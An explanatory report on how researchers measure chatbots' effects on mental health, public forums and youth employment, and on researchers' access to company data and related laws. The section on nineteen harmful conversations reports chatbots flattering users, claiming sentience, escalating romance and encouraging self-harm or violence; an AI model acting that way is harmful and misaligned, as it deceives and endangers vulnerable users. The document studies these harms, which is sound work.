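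People who used the chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, whichever of the three measures of companionship the researchers used. In the survey data, people who used chatbots more intensively overall reported higher well-being. People who combined heavy use with companionship reported especially low well-being, but only when the researchers measured companionship with the multiple-choice question.

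Participants with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for company. The link between this use and low well-being was about the same for people with small and large social networks, and a further test ruled out all but a small difference. The researchers therefore found no evidence that companionship helped or harmed people with small networks more than others. But the link may arise because unhappy people seek out companions, whatever the size of their network.

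Surveying the same people over time should help identify causes, because a cause has to come before its effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. After they controlled for initial well-being and later use, heavier initial use did not directly predict lower well-being at the end.

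According to the paper's subtitle, however, sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being". This refers to an indirect link, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the association between early and later use by the association between later use and later well-being. The products were small, at −0.02 to −0.03 on a standardised scale. The first association runs forward in time, but the second compares use and well-being in the same survey, so an unhappy year could instead have led people to use the chatbots more.

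Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which the researchers think explains much of their lower well-being. They measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so it is also unclear whether heavier use reduced that contact or resulted from having less of it. The experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks is better evidence that AI displaces human company, because the people who stopped were chosen at random.

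The follow-up lost 62.9% of its participants, largely because most of the original group had left the website that recruited them. People who were happier at the start, or who had used the chatbots more intensively, were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for these differences, but not for any they hadn't recorded.

### Nineteen harmful conversations

Researchers can study severe harm by looking for people who have experienced it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, one of whom had died by suicide. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group.

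The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read the logs and developed 28 codes for classifying the messages. Six covered sycophancy, four covered romantic or friendly attachment, eight covered delusions and claims about the chatbot's nature, and eight covered suicide and violence. The other two covered users' isolation and their mentions of a mental disorder. A language model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, using the three preceding messages as context, and the researchers counted high scores as matches.

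| What the message did | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restated what the user had said, to show understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

These rates are approximate. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, but agreement was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 flagged for violence. Their review removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages the model had missed, such as those that mentioned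 suicide only in euphemisms.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged them in 16.7%. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently a mix-up of the two figures.) These percentages are shares of messages, so one person in repeated crises could account for many of the messages.

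The logs preserve the order of events, so researchers can trace how a spiral develops. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have both talked longer and fallen in love. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A developer could test for sequences like these, for instance by checking whether a model starts claiming to have feelings hundreds of messages into a conversation.

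The logs can't show how common such spirals are, because Moore and colleagues selected the logs by outcome. Every participant had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion.

Logs from harmed users alone also cannot show how well a warning sign predicts harm. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, 100 of whom fall into a spiral, and it tells all 100 that it is sentient. If it also tells 1% of its other users, about 100,000 people hear the claim without coming to harm, and a user who hears it has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a spiral. If it tells only 100 other users, the chance is 1 in 2. The logs of the 100 harmed users would be identical in both cases.

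Moore and colleagues warn that many of their codes also fit ordinary conversations, so a comparison group would help. Researchers could collect logs from people of similar ages who used the same model just as heavily without harm, and compare how often the chatbot claimed to be sentient or praised users' ideas in the two groups. This design, called a case-control study, can identify what distinguishes the harmful conversations, but it can't measure how many there are.

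### What psychiatrists write down

A Danish team avoided depending on volunteers by searching the medical records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. Among more than 10 million clinical notes, 181 notes about 126 patients contained "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 misspellings. Two researchers independently judged whether each of these notes was compatible with harm, then settled their disagreements. They found notes compatible with harm for 38 patients, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five with eating disorders.

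That is 0.07% of the patients, but it is not a rate of harm, because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. The search would also have missed a note recording only that a man "talks to an AI".

In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked consecutive new patients at a German psychotherapy clinic between October 2025 and March 2026 whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had. In Denmark, only 0.23% of patients had any mention of a chatbot in their notes. The German patients came later, when chatbots were more popular, and had different illnesses, but a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that most chatbot use is not recorded in patients' notes. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on patients' chatbot use, points out that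 even patients who mention using a chatbot may not reveal what they told it.

The Danish count could also be too high because it included patients whose delusions were *about* a chatbot, even if using one had not made them worse. People with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Someone who now believes that ChatGPT is watching him might have believed the same of a radio a century ago.

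Mentions of chatbots rose over the study period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He also fears the cases found are "the tip of the iceberg". Both could well be true, but the records can't show how much of the rise comes from patients rather than staff.

Clinicians who know a patient can weigh possible causes, which a keyword search can't do. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. This is still a judgement about what would have happened without the chatbot, but it draws on the patient's drug use, treatment and history.

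### Support groups, incident databases and lawsuits

Support groups may hear from people who never see a psychiatrist. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. The affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide.

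Relatives and friends described social isolation more often than the affected people did, by 54 percentage points, possibly because someone in an acute delusion may not recognise what is happening, or because families may write in about the worst cases. The two raters often disagreed about whether a brief account described a delusion, and nobody verified the reports. Morrin and colleagues present the reports as early signals for others to investigate, and make no claim about prevalence or cause. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants came from the same support group, so the two studies may include some of the same people.

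The reports also can't show which products are more dangerous. ChatGPT appeared in 68.1% of them and Character.AI in 8.1%, but ChatGPT has far more users. A fair comparison would need the number of people who use each product, and ideally how long they spend on it and what state they are in when they start.

Of the 86 people who dated the onset of harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update and introduced memory across chats. But the timing could also reflect publicity, which helps people recognise what happened to them and find somewhere to report it. *The New York Times* published a prominent story about chatbot delusions in June, the support group opened its form on 7 August, and later that month the newspaper reported on a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide.

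Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports even if the number of people harmed stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people are harmed each month and one in 200 reports it to a support group, which then receives five reports. If a famous case raises the share to one in 40, the group receives 25.

Incident databases, which collect news reports of harm involving AI, inherit this problem and can add errors of their own. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one. Its entry on the Danish research, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that mentions 54,000 patients. The entry classes this as an incident because chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and even suicides. The Danish researchers had found 38 possible cases and said their notes were not evidence of cause. Another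 entry might describe a single death, so the number of entries isn't a count of people harmed.

Incident databases and lawsuits are most likely to pick up harms with an identifiable victim, a named product and a quotable transcript. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. Such claims are one side's account until a court tests them, and they overrepresent families who found the chats and could get a lawyer. People are also unlikely to sue over small harms spread across many users, such as a slight increase in loneliness.

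Individual cases can still reveal a danger that no test was designed to detect. Psychiatric Times (2025) reported in October that it knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms, so doctors and journalists were doing much of this work. After widely reported suicides, OpenAI described changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and Character.AI announced an end to open-ended chats for users under 18. One well-documented death can justify such changes even if no one knows how many others there have been.

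### People who say a chatbot helped

Many users report benefits. A British study cited in *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* found that one in three adults had used generative AI for emotional support, and that two in three reported some benefit. The Danish records described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to learn about their illness or for company, and 38 with possible harm. Korean psychiatrists surveyed for *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* generally associated limited use with benefit, and intensive use with worsening symptoms and disrupted treatment. One psychiatrist saw symptoms improve in a patient who had asked ChatGPT to help organise their feelings instead of offering comfort.

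Benefit and harm can also occur in the same group. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports a survey of 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for support. Most already had professional care, and their most common reason for using AI was that they didn't want to burden other people. Benefits were widespread, but participants who had thought about suicide in the past year described relying more on AI and receiving more replies that could facilitate harm. Diel and colleagues' patients generally rated chatbots positively, yet 82 of the 121 who had used one in a personal crisis found it unhelpful.

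Reports of benefit need the same scrutiny as reports of harm. People who feel better after a bad month may credit the chatbot with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. The trial is much stronger evidence, but it tested a chatbot designed for treatment, so its results may not apply to general-purpose products.

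Some users say that a chatbot stopped them from killing themselves. Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots can contribute to suicide prevention. No one can verify what a particular person would have done without the conversation, including when a family believes a chatbot caused a death.

But a prevented suicide, unlike a death, usually leaves no record. Suppose one chatbot causes ten suicides a year and prevents 50, while another causes five and prevents none. An incident database that caught every death would make the first look twice as dangerous, although its users would be safer overall. Case-based evidence misses benefits much as telemetry misses harms, because in both the important outcomes happen where nobody records them. The ten deaths would still be a reason to fix the first chatbot, if its developer could do so without losing whatever prevented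 the 50.

Surveys of satisfied users have the opposite bias, because people who have died can't answer them and people who found a chatbot useless may have stopped using it before the survey began. Asking every new patient about both help and harm, as the German clinic did, reduces both problems. It would still miss people who died before they reached a clinic and people a chatbot helped so much that they never needed one.

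## Natural experiments and population statistics

AI can affect people who never use it. A graduate may miss out on a first job because the employer bought an AI tool. A programmer may search for an answer that was never posted because others with the same question asked ChatGPT in private. Randomised tests on individuals capture such effects poorly because one person's treatment changes another's outcome, and researchers cannot run a larger test by barring half of a country's employers from using chatbots. Researchers who study markets, institutions and public knowledge therefore rely on population statistics and on natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a launch, an update or a ban affects some groups more than others.

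### Comparing changes

Suppose a programming forum gets 1,000 questions a week before a chatbot comes out and 700 a week a year later. A before-and-after comparison attributes the whole 30% drop to the chatbot, although many other things happened that year.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that the event should not have affected. Suppose questions on a woodworking forum, whose members have little use for the chatbot, fell 10% over the same year, from 500 a week to 450. If the programming forum would also have lost 10% without the chatbot, it would now be getting 900 questions a week. It gets 700, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is a loss of 200 questions a week, or 22% of 900.

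The estimate depends on the assumption, known as parallel trends, that both groups would have changed alike without the event. It also depends on whether "alike" means by the same number or by the same percentage. If the programming forum would have lost 50 questions, as the woodworking forum did, rather than 10% of its questions, the effect is 250 questions. When the groups differ in size, researchers often compare percentage changes by taking logarithms.

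Researchers can't test the assumption directly because they can't observe the same year without the chatbot. They usually check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years. Similar trends are reassuring but not conclusive, because a rival programming site might have opened in the same month as the chatbot. The comparison group must also be unaffected by the chatbot's release. The estimate is too small if woodworkers also took some of their questions to the chatbot, and too large if programmers took theirs to the woodworking forum.

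### Updates that users mourned

A product update happens on a known day, and users don't choose it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied two updates in a 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, described in Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

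The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

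These before-and-after figures lack a comparison group, but that matters less when a change is this large and abrupt. Few other events could have nearly tripled the share of negative posts about Replika within a month. The number of upset users is harder to estimate, because the figures are shares of posts. Suppose a forum has 100 posts a day, of which 13 are negative. If an update prompts 40 angry posts a day from people who rarely write there, and the regulars post as before, the negative share rises to 38% (53 out of 140). Reddit users also choose to post, and De Freitas expects them to react more strongly than the average user.

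The reaction was stronger for Replika, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But Replika's users had no warning, whereas OpenAI had announced its update. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o after protests, so some of the later ChatGPT posts may come from people who had their old model back.

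The study measures the harm of losing a feature, not whether people were better or worse off while they had it. Grief might mean that the chatbot gave real support, that users had come to depend on it, or both. De Freitas recommends that companies minimise updates that change a model's warmth, but following this advice strictly would make it hard to correct a flattering model. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery made people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. An update that removes flattery could therefore cause a month of angry posts and still leave users better off.

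### Questions that left Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, so one answer can help thousands of later readers. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compared posts before and after ChatGPT's release and found 22% fewer answers afterward, and 26% fewer questions with an answer that the asker had accepted. The study had no comparison group, so these figures include any decline already under way.

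*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites. The researchers expected ChatGPT to be a weaker substitute for these sites. Relative to them, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the later, published version of the 2023 study, by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, put the fall at 25% within six months, with the largest drops in posts about the most widely used programming languages. The decline grew steadily, so the estimate depends partly on when the study period ends. If ChatGPT also drew questions away from the mathematics sites, both estimates are too low.

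The early version found no significant change in how users voted on the typical post, which is some evidence that the site hadn't lost only its poor questions. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) followed the site for 156 weeks after the release of generative AI, far longer than any trial of chatbot users, and found a marked shift in difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, and intermediate ones from 53% to 35%, so the share of advanced questions rose from about 13% to 58%. A statistical test showed that the trends changed direction or speed around the release, but the study had no comparison site to rule out other causes. The larger share also doesn't show that the number of advanced questions rose, because that number would have fallen if the total dropped by more than about 77%.

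Other forums may not have declined as Stack Overflow did. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask for information with control communities, and its main estimate was a rise of about 5%. The interval around that estimate excludes any fall larger than 3.4%, which rules out a decline in these communities as large as Stack Overflow's, or as large as the 8.3% that another team had reported for Reddit advice forums. However, the main comparison covers only the six months after ChatGPT's release, and the largest changes came later.

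The Stack Overflow result is therefore good evidence about one site and its closest substitutes, but it doesn't do much to show that chatbots are reducing activity on public forums in general. A missing question also isn't necessarily a harm, since the person who asked ChatGPT instead may have had a good answer within a minute. Any loss falls on later readers who would have found the public answer, and post counts don't measure how many of them there were or whether they found help elsewhere.

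### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most disputed population study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups.

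By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. Comparing the headline figures across versions therefore exaggerates the shortfall's growth.

Older workers provide another comparison, because a slump in software or finance should also hurt 45-year-olds in those fields. Yet experienced workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from slower hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also matched the payrolls with Anthropic's records of the tasks people bring to Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them, but not where they mostly worked alongside it.

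Over the same period, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, and employment of all 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, so these results don't amount to mass unemployment. The 19% shortfall is not the share of jobs lost, because displaced workers can take jobs in the comparison group. For example, if 57 of 100 young workers have exposed jobs, roughly the split in the payroll data, and three of them move to other work, exposed employment falls by 5% and other employment rises by 7%. The shortfall is then 11%, though all 100 still have jobs.

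The assumption of parallel trends also fails. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as office work held up in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the relative gain had disappeared by November 2022, so a return to normal should have stopped there, but the gap kept widening for more than three years. This is a reasonable argument against a temporary pandemic effect, but it doesn't rule out a lasting change that began in the pandemic.

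Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. If graduates' prospects worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But language models may do best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college. In that case, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

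The payroll sample isn't typical of the country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey by the Census Bureau, with an interval that includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and caution against applying the size of the gap to the whole economy.

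### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that working from home deserves much of the blame. Remote staff are harder to supervise and learn more slowly from colleagues, which makes a beginner a worse investment. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

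Most jobs that AI could change are also jobs that people can do at home. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. When Lambert and Schindler analysed each factor alone, an increase of two standard deviations in either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021–22 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

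The Harvard economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, and that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level on the day of ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT can't have started that decline, though it could have prolonged it.

In the payroll data, however, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on their own data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the results disagree because the data sets differ. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements, and defined "junior"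 by position and work history instead of age.

The payroll analysis uses millions of records but effectively compares only about 600 occupations, because exposure does not vary among workers in the same occupation. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.77 between two explanations makes the margin of error on each about 1.6 times as wide as if they were unrelated. If one is also measured less accurately, its effect can be wrongly attributed to the other. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result.

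Remote work and AI may not be separate explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that firms that went remote were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If remote work led some employers to adopt AI, adjusting for remote work would hide part of AI's effect, much as adjusting for education might. Researchers need a theory of how AI changes hiring to decide which factors to adjust for, and they can't get that theory from the employment figures.

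### Evidence from graduates, other countries and managers

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, review several studies that found smaller effects than the payroll data suggest. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US graduates. This counts against claims of a surge in graduate joblessness, but is compatible with the 19% shortfall, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café or went back to university isn't unemployed. A New York Fed analysis did find rising unemployment among younger graduates, but linked it to remote work and found that AI didn't explain it, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

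In data from 110 economies, Ando and colleagues found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than senior ones. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that AI adoption was not the main driver of falling early-career employment in Denmark. Studying adoption avoids guessing which jobs AI could affect, but employers that choose to adopt it may have been planning to hire differently anyway.

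In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and randomly varied the description of the work for which a firm needed extra capacity. Managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work required judgement and knowledge of the context than when it was routine, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. This makes it more plausible that AI replaces some entry-level workers, though the managers were responding to a hypothetical vacancy.

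The managers had also said how they expected AI to affect their real hiring over the next two years. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and was likely to keep falling, 41.9% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with flat or mixed revenue. Struggling firms may have more reason to replace people with AI, or they may be about to hire fewer people anyway and find AI a convenient explanation, so even an employer's own account of a decision may not identify its cause.

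Together, these studies make it likely that young Americans have lost ground in white-collar jobs exposed to AI, and plausible that AI is one of the causes. They don't establish how much of the decline AI caused, and its effect up to 2025 could have been close to zero.

### Tracing an effect to one model

Even if economists agreed that AI had caused half of the shortfall, they couldn't say which AI system was responsible. ChatGPT's release is a convenient starting date, but employers have since bought tools from several companies and replaced them with newer versions. A developer deciding whether to release its next model would therefore learn very little.

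Attribution is easier when the event concerns a single product. A reaction in the Reddit posts could be attributed to GPT-5 within a month, but the posts came only from people who used ChatGPT and wrote about it. Effects that spread through a labour market take years to build up, and many other things change in that time. The August 2026 payroll results came more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and the national survey that the researchers used as a check ended in 2024.

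Comparing places with different levels of AI use may help. In the states with the most Claude use per worker, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19%, and the fall was smallest in the states with the least use. But states with many Claude users may also have more technology firms and remote workers. A developer could create a cleaner comparison by releasing a product in some randomly chosen regions a year before others, though a year may be too short for employers to change how they hire.

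## Who can get the data, and under what rules

Only the developer could run that regional comparison, and it would also decide who saw the results. Social media is easier for outsiders to study because they can collect public posts and count what a feed promotes. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and later worked on the European Union's rules for researchers' access to data, points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that only the user and the company can see a chat. An outside audit is therefore slow and may depend on users handing over their own records.

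Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, spent months confiding in a ChatGPT therapist she called Harry. Her parents, her closest friend and her human therapist did not know how bad things were, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She died by suicide in February 2025. Months later her friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation, which her family might otherwise never have known existed.

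Researchers who can't get real conversations have to simulate them. Jared Moore, who later analysed the logs of 19 people harmed by chatbots, first gave commercial chatbots scripted mental health scenarios. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that the chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts 80% of the time. The exercise convinced Moore that simulations weren't enough. In separate interviews with nine people who had been through delusional spirals, more than half had first used the chatbot for work or practical tasks, and a test that starts with a delusion can't show how such use led to one.

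### Routes to a private conversation

A company that studies its own product has the widest coverage but the least independence, because it also chooses the definitions and decides what to publish.

Working with a university changes this only as far as the agreement allows. OpenAI and Harvard researchers found that about 77% of ChatGPT conversations were about practical guidance, writing or looking for information, while 1.9% of messages were about relationships and "social-emotional issues", according to Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*. Readers without access to the messages can't recount them under a broader definition, or check whether the 1.9% comes from nearly all users or from a few who talk about little else. The academics in Meta's 2020 election project had a stronger position because they had the final say over publication, though Meta still controlled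 the feed.

Users can donate their data to researchers without the company's permission. EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their own data, and ChatGPT lets users export their chats. But it is hard to get enough people to donate. Only about a fifth of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2025 donated their chats.

The Human Line Project, the support group that supplied some of Moore's participants, had gathered almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026. Mills Rodrigo describes it as the largest repository of such chat logs outside the AI companies. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, says only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone looking for therapy. Brisson wants the evidence to persuade governments to regulate chatbots, and people choose whether to send him their stories, so the collection can't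 show what is typical.

Relying on donated chats can bias an estimate of harm in either direction. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users, 100 have had a harmful conversation, so the true rate is 1%, and 20% of the unharmed users donate their chats. If only 5% of the harmed users donate because the rest are ashamed, researchers receive five harmful cases from 1,985 donors and estimate a rate of 0.25%. If anger leads 60% of the harmed users to donate, the estimate is 2.9%.

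A browser extension can record volunteers' chats as they happen, so participants can't choose afterwards which ones to share. But it can't record chats in phone apps, and a company can obstruct it by changing its website or closing the researchers' accounts.

Courts can compel a company to hand over records without each user's consent. In November 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI, over its privacy objections, to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to *The New York Times* and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement. The order covers far more material than any donated collection, but the publishers wanted it as evidence of copying, and they can't pass it to psychologists under the court's confidentiality rules.

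### Access that companies took back

Belli recalls that social media companies began giving outsiders some access to internal data in the late 2010s, partly because they realised their products might seriously affect society. No US law required them to continue.

In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how political advertisers targeted its users. The researchers relied on a browser extension that volunteers installed, so even this fairly independent method depended on Facebook allowing it. In 2023 Twitter ended free academic access to its API, which let programs request posts in bulk, and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024.

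Losses like these do the most damage to research on harms that develop slowly. A team that had collected the same measure every month for five years would have had to stop, and it couldn't have filled the gap later, because users delete posts and platforms change their algorithms.

Companies did have a reason to be careful about sharing data. An academic at Cambridge University had used a personality quiz to collect data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. That case justifies checks on who gets private data and what they do with it, but it is a poor argument for closing CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts, or for pricing academics out of access to public tweets.

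Chatbot companies could end their current arrangements just as easily. Anthropic voluntarily let three outside groups seek answers to their own questions in its usage data in 2026, and it could refuse next year.

### What the law requires

Some laws now require companies to supply evidence, though they differ greatly in what they cover.

| Rule | What a company must supply | Does it cover harms of use? | Who checks |
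|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Data that approved researchers need to study "systemic risks" | Yes, including serious harm to mental well-being | A national regulator approves the request, and outside researchers do the analysis |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | Partly, since deaths and serious harm to health count as incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, working largely from the company's own tests |
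| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and reports of critical safety incidents | No, it concerns catastrophes | State officials receive the incident reports, but no outsider has to confirm the company's tests |
| California's SB 243 | A yearly report on crisis referrals and suicide protocols, starting in July 2027 | Yes, but the report covers only suicide | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention receives and publishes the data |
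| New York's AI companion law | No data, only a protocol for suicidal users and reminders that the companion isn't human | It requires safeguards, not evidence | The state attorney general |

Article 40 comes closest to what researchers of everyday harm need. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, often Ireland, decides whether to approve the request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed procedure for non-public data took effect in October 2025.

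These duties apply only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, for which the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million over the six months to September 2025, but at the end of 2025 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. If it is designated as a search engine, it could still be unclear whether the duties cover personal conversations, in which ChatGPT often doesn't search. A chatbot built into an already designated platform, as Grok is into X, may come under the rules through the platform.

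The AI Act's duties fall on the developer of a model, whatever product the model is used in. For the most capable models, the developer must test for systemic risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Dangerous-capability evaluations usually cover the first three. The fourth concerns attempts to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. A developer must also consider other risks to public health and society, but it makes the first judgement about whether any of them is systemic, so it could easily leave out a slight rise in loneliness.

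The Code's incident rules cover more of ordinary use. Once a signatory knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, it has to report a death within 10 days and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15. This could cover a suicide after months of conversation, but only if the developer heard about it, and Sophie Rottenberg's family took months to find her chats. Incident reports also have the same weaknesses as other case-based evidence.

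SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hundred separate deaths after conversations with a chatbot would not meet that definition. Belli objects that under both SB 53 and the AI Act, the company runs the evaluation, chooses the method and defines the harmful behaviour. He compares this with EU food law, which defines "safe" and has national authorities take samples. The comparison works less well for harms such as over-reliance on a chatbot. Inspectors can measure a contaminant in milk with an agreed test, but researchers still disagree about how to measure over-reliance, so a threshold set in law now might be a bad one. An inspector could still check whether a company had honestly counted the cases that met its own definition.

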